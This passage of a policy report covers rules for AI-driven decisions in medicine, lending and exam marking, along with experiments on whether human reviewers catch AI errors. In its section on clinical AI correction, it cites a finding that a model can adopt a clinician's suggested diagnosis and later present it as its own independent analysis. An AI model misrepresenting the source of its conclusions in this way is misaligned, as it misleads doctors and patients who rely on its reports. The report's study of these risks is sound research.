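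### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. In a *JAMA Health Forum* opinion article, he argues that the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) supported the plan, according to the society's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

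A good argument for separate treatment is that centres building their own models control most of the correction process. They have the patients' records, employ the developers and can retrain a model when their patients change. A commercial manufacturer may serve hundreds of hospitals and see outcomes from only a few. Commercial rules could also stop useful work, since a team building a model for 300 patients a year with a rare disease has no sales to pay for an application. If the framework required centres to register their models and publish results, researchers such as Dabek and Lunde could also count systems that they can't count now.

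One objection is that the same institution would build the model, use it and judge whether it works. A department that has spent two years on a model may be slow to report that it fails, for the reasons Argyris gave. The patient's risk doesn't depend on who wrote the software, so a manufacturer could fairly object if its sepsis alert needed FDA authorisation and a similar one built by a university hospital did not. A centre may also lend its model to a small affiliated hospital that has different patients and nobody to check the results. A framework based on the centre's expertise would not suit that hospital.

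UC Health's *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026), from the University of California's six academic health centres, asks the government for sandboxes, in which institutions try new tools under supervision with some rules relaxed. A sandbox would be easier to end if it failed, but a model that proved useful would eventually have to leave it and meet a permanent standard.

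Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter favour licensing clinical AI, especially systems that plan and carry out tasks without human supervision, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. They want Congress to set up an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department. If the licence depended on what the system does, a university hospital and a company would face the same test, and the regulator could suspend a licence when performance declined. The new office would need staff who can evaluate these systems and outcome data from the hospitals that use them.

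## Legal texts across sectors: duties on the system and rights over the decision

Legal rules for AI-driven decisions can place duties on the system or give the affected person rights over a particular decision. A licence for clinical AI would be a duty on the system, because a regulator would judge the software and its use as a whole without a patient having to complain first. Most rules for bank models and medical devices work the same way. The notice that a US lender sends a refused applicant is an example of an individual right. General AI laws mix the two approaches. The European Union's AI Act consists mostly of duties on systems, while Colorado's new law drops many such duties and relies more on individual rights. Many of these provisions don't apply yet, so we can learn from the texts what institutions will have to do, but not how well they will do it.

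### A refused loan and a disputed exam mark

Suppose a lender refuses a nurse a loan because a credit bureau has mistakenly put missed payments by another person with the same name in her file. The lender decides on 10,000 applications a month and monitors its refusal and default rates. One mixed-up file has no visible effect on those rates, so the lender would miss the error even with excellent monitoring. If the nurse has a right to see the reasons for the refusal and the data used, she can spot the error at once. With rights to correction and human review, she could then have the file corrected and her application reconsidered.

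The same rights do little to help market traders whom the model wrongly rates as bad risks, because a reviewer who reopens one trader's file finds correct data and a model that worked as designed. A duty to test the model on different groups of applicants is more likely to expose the error, provided the lender has made some loans to traders.

Exam marking shows the same contrast. Suppose a scoring engine marks 40,000 essays, and the exam authority accepts it if it agrees with human markers on 90% of them. One student writes a good answer as a dialogue and gets two points out of five. The engine can pass with 4,000 such disagreements, but a human review can correct this student's mark.

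Suppose an update makes the engine take a point off 2,000 essays because their paragraphs are short. If 5% of those students ask for a review, human markers correct 100 marks and the other 1,900 stay wrong. Each reviewer sees one low mark and may never learn that colleagues have corrected the same mistake 99 times. The authority could find the pattern by comparing marks before and after the update, then re-mark all 2,000.

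Individual rights depend on people knowing about them and having the time to use them. Duties on the system depend on an institution that looks for its own errors, or a regulator that requires it to. A duty to search successful complaints for patterns would connect the two approaches. Neither the EU's AI Act nor Colorado's law spells out such a duty, though the EU's monitoring rules come close.

### Which uses the EU AI Act covers

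The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses that the Act lists in an annex. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that need outside certification under EU safety law.

| Use | High-risk? | Main duties apply from | Right to an explanation under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking exams or deciding admissions | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
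| Watching for cheating during tests | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Scoring the credit of individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Scoring the credit of companies | No | – | No |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | – | No |
| Setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Emergency triage of patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Medical devices that need outside certification | Yes | 2 August 2028 | No, unless the use is also on the list |

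The bank in the first section that used a model for loans to mid-sized companies would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. A sepsis alert that a company sells to hospitals would normally need certification as a device. A hospital that builds its own alert under the EU's in-house exemption doesn't need an outside certifier, so its alert may not be high-risk.

A listed use can also be exempt from the high-risk category if the software does only a narrow or preparatory task, or checks work that a person has already finished. One example in the Act is software that checks for departures from a teacher's usual grading pattern. Software that profiles people cannot be exempt. The provider decides whether its software qualifies and must document its reasons. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), simplifies the registration of exempt systems but lets national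 authorities request the provider's assessment.

### The duties that matter for correction

Suppose a company sells a new essay-scoring engine to a public exam authority in the EU after the Act's duties begin. The engine must automatically record events while it runs, and the company, as provider, and the authority, as deployer, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be long enough for a student who contests a mark in the summer. A lender would need its records for much longer to connect a default in the third year of a loan with the version of the model that approved it. The Act states what the logs are for, such as monitoring and identifying risks, but for an exam engine it doesn't specify what each entry must contain. An authority that wants to trace every mark to a version of the engine would be wise to require this in the contract.

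The provider must also design the engine so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse a mark, and stop the system. The exam authority must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendment relaxed a more general duty to train staff in AI, but the specific requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems remain, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out. Human oversight in this sense is a duty on the system and doesn't entitle a student to have a person read their essay.

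Once the engine is in service, the exam authority must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the authority has reason to think the engine endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. The provider must collect and analyse data on the engine's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. Successful complaints could feed back into the model through this data, if the authority passes them on to the provider.

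For systems that keep learning after sale, the provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The wording fits continuously learning software better than a credit model that staff retrain once a year, although feedback loops can occur in both. If a provider describes future changes in such a system's first assessment, those changes don't trigger a new assessment. This resembles the change control plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices.

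Providers must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 if someone has died. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An update that wrongly took a point off 2,000 essays for short paragraphs would probably not qualify, but it might if dyslexic students wrote short paragraphs more often, because the error could then amount to discrimination. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries and deaths, so for these devices the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), some reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose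 model behind it.

Before first using the engine, the exam authority must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score individuals' credit or price life and health insurance. In the assessment, the institution names the groups the system could harm, describes the human oversight and explains what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It sends the results to the regulator and updates the assessment when circumstances change. The duty covers only the listed uses, so a public hospital that introduces a certified diagnostic device generally doesn't have to do an assessment.

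To check whether its system makes more errors for one ethnic group, an institution needs to know people's ethnicity, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. The amendment lets deployers, as well as providers, process sensitive data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. It doesn't oblige anyone to search for bias, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

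### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

According to the amendment's preamble, the EU delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities and certification arrangements. Without a standard, the maker of an essay engine has to guess how much testing is enough, and a device maker that needs a certifier cannot comply if none is ready. The Commission had proposed to start the duties six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards were available. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council of member states insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but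 providers will face the same problem if the standards are late again.

The case against the delay is that some of the most useful duties need no technical standard. An exam authority, for example, can appoint a trained overseer or keep its logs without one. The EU could have postponed only the requirements that depended on standards. Instead, students and borrowers must wait until December 2027 for protections that were due in August 2026.

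The delay also enlarges the group of systems that are exempt from the duties. If a provider lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This could discourage providers from correcting flaws. Suppose a lender's credit model went on sale in November 2027 and the provider discovers a serious flaw a year later. Redesigning the model may oblige the provider to meet all the high-risk requirements, which it could avoid by leaving the flaw alone. Routine retraining may well not count as a significant change, so the problem would mainly affect larger repairs. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick, but systems for private lenders have no such deadline.

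Parliament wanted the AI Act's requirements to apply to medical devices and other regulated products only through each product's own safety law, but the final text does this only for machinery. Makers of medical devices that use AI must therefore follow both the Act and device law, although the Commission can remove the Act's requirements where device law protects people equally well.

### Explanations and solely automated decisions

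AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the Commission's first draft of the AI Act gave no rights to people affected by AI systems. The final Act includes a right to explanation. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't entitle the person to a correction or a new decision, and it applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. According to *The Right to Explanation* (2025), there are also structural weaknesses in the right's enforceability.

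It is unclear when this right begins. The amendment postponed the sections that classify high-risk systems and set the main duties, but Article 86, which grants the right, is in a different chapter. Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, people will probably struggle to use it before December 2027.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has in principle forbidden decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and are based "solely" on automated processing. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

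The word "solely" seemed to let lenders avoid the rule, because a bank could say that its loan officer made the decision even if the officer always followed the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a bank a poor score for a customer, and the bank refused the loan. When the customer asked how the score worked, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

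The Court rejected this argument and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the customer could not have got an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would have owed none because it didn't make the decision, and the bank couldn't have given one because it didn't know how the score worked. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If a bank overrode poor scores in a third of cases, it would be less clear whether the score counted as a decision.

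In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, because hardly any customer could use it. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

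The refused borrower in the banking section would learn from such an explanation that fixing either problem would have been enough, which the US notice left out. The explanation can also expose a fault. If a different postcode would have reversed the decision, the applicant and the regulator can question the use of postcode specifically. A company that wants to keep details secret must show them to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

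The GDPR right still does not cover decisions in which a person plays a real part. A revised directive on consumer credit, which EU countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026, closes much of this gap for lending. An applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review when the credit check involved automated processing, even if an employee made the final decision.

### Colorado's first law and its replacement

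In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state with a comprehensive law on the development and use of AI, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. The law mainly aimed to prevent discrimination in decisions on matters such as credit, education and health care. Critics called it unworkable and especially hard on small companies. The Trump administration objected that such laws force developers to take race and sex into account.

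Colorado's original AI law was due to apply from February 2026, but this was later postponed to 30 June. In April the AI company xAI sued to stop the law, and the federal government asked to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. The Colorado General Assembly passed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 12 May, and the governor signed it two days later. It applies from 1 January 2027.

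| | 2024 law | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Annual impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Kept, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Information after an adverse decision | Principal reasons and the AI system's role | Description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
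| Correction of wrong data | Required | Kept, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | Kept, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe human review as new, but the 2024 law already provided for it on appeal. The new law adds a definition, under which the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". For the nurse, this would mean looking at her payment records. The phrase "commercially reasonable" is the weak point, because a lender that refuses thousands of small loans a month could argue that careful review of each one would cost more than the loans would earn.

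Colorado's law applies if a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. This is a lower threshold than the GDPR's "solely" or the AI Act preamble's reference to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*. But the Colorado law excludes tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review, so it may not cover the language model in the banking section that left a source of income out of a summary.

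Some duties on the system remain. Developers must give deployers instructions for monitoring and human review, tell them about known limitations and material updates, and keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years. After an adverse decision, a person can ask which version was involved. An institution could use such records to find everyone affected by a faulty version, but the main provisions on notices, records and review don't require it to reopen their cases. Without the annual impact assessment, the institution also has less reason to look for faults.

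The law makes allowances for existing rules in each sector. Schools can use their established procedures for student records, and lenders can add the required information to the federal credit notice. The law also accommodates insurers, health bodies covered by federal privacy law and FDA-regulated devices, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The firm adds that the law voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of these systems. A software company therefore can't make a hospital pay for discrimination the company caused itself.

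The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem first. The act gives affected people no right to sue, so a person whose request for review goes unanswered depends on the state to act.

The repeal eliminated the law that xAI had challenged in court, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had confirmed that he would not enforce it, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Weiser's office has until 1 January 2027, the day the new duties begin, to adopt rules on notices, correction and human review. Those rules could specify how much detail a refused applicant gets, and perhaps what "commercially reasonable" means.

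### England's human-marker rule

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, requires human judgement before a student gets a mark. It oversees 248 awarding organisations, which issue nearly 12 million certificates a year (Ofqual, 2026). In September 2023 it told all of them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, the rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", so a person must also take part when a student challenges a mark. Texas could not use its current arrangement for these qualifications, because its engine alone marks many of the answers.

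Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons for the position. The existing rules require human judgement in marking, and AI could make marking unfair through bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Better technology could overcome the second objection, but even a perfect scoring engine would not meet the requirement for human judgement unless Ofqual changed its rules or its interpretation of them. Ofqual has reason to be cautious, since the government had to abandon its grading algorithm for A-levels, the main school-leaving exams, in 2020.

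The word "sole" in the 2024 policy leaves room for dispute. An exam board could have an engine mark every essay and a person check one in ten, or have a person approve each mark in a few seconds. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Williamson that Ofqual published in January 2026, states in its introduction that using AI as a "sole or primary" marker would not comply, which is stricter than the 2024 policy. The paper also acknowledges that regulators have yet to settle how much human involvement accountability requires. Having a person re-mark everything would remove most of the savings from using AI.

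In a blog post on Williamson's paper *Using AI in marking* (2026), Ofqual described AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". This was the regulator's judgement in January 2026, and models have improved since. It was not a test result, because the paper expressly doesn't review how well different systems mark. The paper supports the narrower conclusion that there was no general case for AI marking and that each qualification needs its own evidence.

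Some of the paper's concerns depend less on the date. Agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that an engine is valid, because the engine may reward features that often accompany good essays, such as length, or repeat the human markers' biases. A system based on a large language model may also give the same essay different marks at different times. An older engine that scores fixed features of a text gives the same mark every time, and experts can fully trace how it reached that mark. This matters when a student asks for a review, since Ofqual regards the ability to challenge a mark as a basic condition of public trust. Williamson warns that methods for explaining the newer systems can give misleading results.

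On 16 July 2026 Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy paper with an updated version. Its official summary puts more weight on innovation, efficiency and economic growth, and commits the regulator to keeping its rules "proportionate, transparent and effective". The accompanying notice, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, states that the regulatory approach "remains the same", so the ban on using AI as the sole marker still applies.

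The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* welcomed the update and urged the sector to move from policy to practice. The association, whose members include technology providers, argues that AI marking should be compared with human markers, who get tired and whose standards drift. It cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The system sent answers to a person when its confidence was low.

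The comparison with human markers is fair, but the association doesn't identify the project or say how often human markers agreed with the same benchmark. A 91% rate might be better than most examiners manage on long essays but would be poor for one-word answers. The referral system also works only if the software's confidence is reliably lower when it is wrong. Williamson cautions that this may not hold for current models. If the software marked an essay wrongly but with high confidence, a person would see it only if the student contested the mark or the exam board happened to check it.

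## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law both rely on a person who can overrule the system. This safeguard depends on that person stepping in when the system is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued that people mostly can't do the checking such policies expect of them, and that the policies then create false confidence in faulty algorithms. Experiments can test the first claim because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Most of the recent experiments involve doctors, and the results partly support Green. Reviewers catch many errors, but they also accept many and reject a good deal of sound advice.

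### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the override rate

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. An institution assessing its reviewers will probably look first at the override rate, the share of outputs that staff change. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no loan recommendations, 80 of them correct, and four reviewers each review all of them.

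| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | Right recommendations overridden (of 80) | Override rate | Right decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every error | 20 | 0 | 20% | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 4 | 16 | 20% | 68 |
| Overrides only good advice | 0 | 20 | 20% | 60 |
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80 |

Three of the reviewers have the same override rate, but they make between 60 and 100 right decisions. Overriding at random is worse than never overriding, because most of the recommendations it changes were right. A reviewer who never overrides may be rubber-stamping, or the model may have made no mistakes that week. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, cites an experiment in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether they were right to depart from the other 30%.

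Acceptance of an AI output is just as hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have reached the same conclusion independently. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* therefore advises clinics to record the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, and to examine changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. Judging these changes requires a known right answer, which lenders and exam authorities often lack.

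### Doctors given right and wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing an AI's answers affected physicians' own. They built CORA, a language model that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

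The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician failed to switch 35.7% of the time, which is under-reliance. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave way 35.4% of the time. The two failure rates were about equal, but the physicians had 171 chances to benefit from CORA and only 48 to be misled by it.

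The published counts also imply that CORA's own answers were right in about 87.5% of cases, five percentage points more than the physicians' answers were after they had reviewed CORA's. The physicians would have done better on these questions by accepting every CORA answer. This may not hold in a clinic, where patients don't come with a list of possible answers and a doctor can notice things that nobody has written down.

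When physicians thought that at least one cited source supported CORA's answer, they adopted 76.9% of the correct advice they needed, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. But when CORA's answer was wrong, the share who kept their own right answer was 34.8% if they saw support for CORA's answer and 92.0% if they did not. The second comparison involves only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, so physicians who were already unsure may have been readier to see support in a source. Even so, the result counts against the expectation that citations make reviewers more critical.

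*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

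If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. But over-reliance may not explain all of that drop. The comparison group had good advice, so the doctors with faulty advice lost useful help and also saw misleading suggestions. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. The same problem affects *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it didn't. Cases that software gets wrong may also be harder for people.

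People sometimes accept wrong advice even when they distrust it. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying images followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but relied little on the AI overall. Specialists who do a task every day have good reason to trust their own judgment, but how much they lose by doing so depends on how good the AI is.

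Under-reliance may also explain why giving doctors a capable model sometimes helps less than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed well on its own. As models improve, rejecting good advice accounts for a larger share of reviewers' errors. A hospital that trains its staff only to be suspicious of AI could lead them to reject good advice more often.

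### Lending, admissions and marking

The largest of these experiments in lending tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination (European Commission's EU Policy Lab, 2025). In Italy and Germany, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some had a generic AI that discriminated, and others had one designed to be fair. Participants followed both equally often, whereas effective reviewers would have followed the discriminatory AI less often. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias.

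The reviewers may have failed because discrimination is hard to see in a single file. The experiment measured fairness, not repayment, so it can't show whether the reviewers improved the bank's predictions of default.

Green and Yiling Chen had earlier studied predictions about criminal defendants. In their 2019 experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm, according to *Man and machine*. The pattern resembles CORA's. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Green and Chen also found that seeing a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations. A loan officer who sees "12% risk of default" might therefore become more cautious and pay less attention to the purpose of the loan, even if the 12% is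 accurate.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* is a field experiment in selective college admissions that tests whether different scores would lead to different decisions about the same applicant. Testing this doesn't require the missing outcome label, which is whether each applicant deserved a place. However, a strong influence may be good or bad, depending on the score.

Researchers could apply the same idea to marking by asking 200 teachers to mark the same essay, which experienced examiners have agreed is worth three points out of five. Half would see no mark, and the others would first see an engine's mark of two. If the first group gave an average of 3.0 and the second 2.4, the engine would have moved the second group's average 60% of the way towards its error. An exam authority that reported only how often its markers changed the engine's marks would miss this, because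 its records wouldn't show whether the engine had influenced a teacher who agreed with a two.

Perhaps the most worrying result for human review comes from an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, which the admissions paper also cites. People monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

### Colonoscopy after months with AI

Reviewers need enough skill to notice when a system is wrong, and hospitals need staff who can work without it when it fails. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published evidence that this skill may decline. They studied colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen, looking only at examinations done without the software. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,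 in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

The study was observational, so nobody randomly assigned when doctors started using AI or which patients they examined without it. The decline remained after adjusting for recorded differences, but the later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons missing from the records. Seasonal changes or trends over time could also explain the decline. Even if the software caused it, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully without AI because they were used to its help.

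Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI software, while they used it, and after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Only the rise among the less experienced doctors while they used the software was statistically significant.

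Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a temporary loss of attention would fit both results. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

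The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill either. The experienced doctors' figures are uncertain enough to allow a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and nearly two years of practice might have hidden a loss. A more convincing test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare their unaided examinations of similar patients.

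### How clinical AI responds to correction

In the experiments so far, the reviewer could replace the AI's answer. A system that advises on a patient for several days keeps making recommendations after someone has rejected one, so its response to the rejection matters too. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, tested this by replaying 300 cases to clinical AI systems. The cases were 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese hospital, 96 from a US one, and 108 teaching cases from several specialties. At each stage, a system received only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient.

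The final diagnosis was a poor indicator of whether earlier decisions were safe. Among the Chinese cases in which a system reached an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included an earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common error was failing to recommend an urgent action. A senior doctor who reviewed only the discharge diagnosis would miss these errors.

The researchers then went back to each system's first significant error and reran the next two stages under four conditions. In the first, the system received no feedback. In the second, it was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In the other two, the feedback explained what was wrong, what to do instead and why, either in a structured format or in prose. Raters with clinical backgrounds judged the results for 150 errors without knowing which feedback the system had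 received, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements.

| Result | Rejection only | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| The original error was gone at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| The error was gone and the new decision was defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The prose version resolved 72.6% of the errors, so the clinical content mattered, not the format. This is a problem for products that give reviewers only "accept" and "reject" buttons. Rejecting a single loan refusal can be enough, since a loan officer makes the new decision. But rejecting one step of a patient's treatment plan gives the system no information about what was wrong with it.

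As a side effect, detailed corrections led to more new problems, by 10.5 percentage points. The margin of error runs from about 2 to 19 points, so the increase is fairly clear but its size is not. Few of the corrections introduced a risk of their own. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems sometimes kept following a correction after the evidence had changed. For example, a doctor might tell a system to withhold a blood thinner until a scan rules out bleeding. If the system still withholds the drug after a clear scan, it makes a new error. This explanation covers only some of the new problems, since claims that the latest evidence did not support made up 21% of them after a correction and 13% after a bare rejection.

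No patient received any of the recommended treatments, and no result was available for any test the real doctors had not ordered. The study covers two stages after each error, and most of its patients were heart patients. At least 100 of the 150 errors came from systems built on fairly small open-weight models, and the strongest current models may respond differently. In a pilot, ten raters assessed the same 50 errors and agreed little more than chance would predict on whether each could cause moderate or severe harm.

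The corrections were also better than those a tired doctor might write, because the researchers prepared them from the evidence available at the time and screened them against what came later. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which the doctor is wrong and the system accepts the error. It warns that a model can adopt a clinician's suggested diagnosis and later present it as the result of independent analysis. A system that readily accepts corrections will also be more easily misled by a clinician's mistakes.

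### Testing the proposed improvements

Reviewers who form their own view before seeing the AI's, as many people suggest they should, can still be misled by it. Chanda's physicians answered first and still gave up more than a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. In a smaller experiment by Edström and colleagues, reported in the thyroid review, 20 operators scanned the same five patients and made biopsy recommendations before and after seeing an AI assessment. Their accuracy was 69.8% before and 69.2% after.

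Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer is still useful, because it creates the record an institution needs to distinguish over-reliance on the AI from independent agreement. It takes longer, since the reviewer has to do the whole task. A hospital must also keep the doctor's view from the model until the model has answered, or the model may repeat it.

The effect of making reviewers state their reasons depends on how the requirement is designed. If staff must justify only their overrides, accepting is easier than overriding and over-reliance could increase. If they must also justify acceptance, they can copy the system's explanation. The evidence on explanations is discouraging. Jabbour and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that showing visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. In Chanda's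 study, physicians had to assess every source, which is close to giving reasons, but wrong answers with convincing sources still misled them.

The evidence for warnings is stronger. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the trial combined the two measures, we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light could also show green for a wrong answer if the three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, for example by misreading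 a rare disease in the same way.

A general warning may also have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias in an experiment with 175 students who classified fictitious tissue samples. No real patients were at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how nurses would respond to the same warning after seeing it on screen for years.

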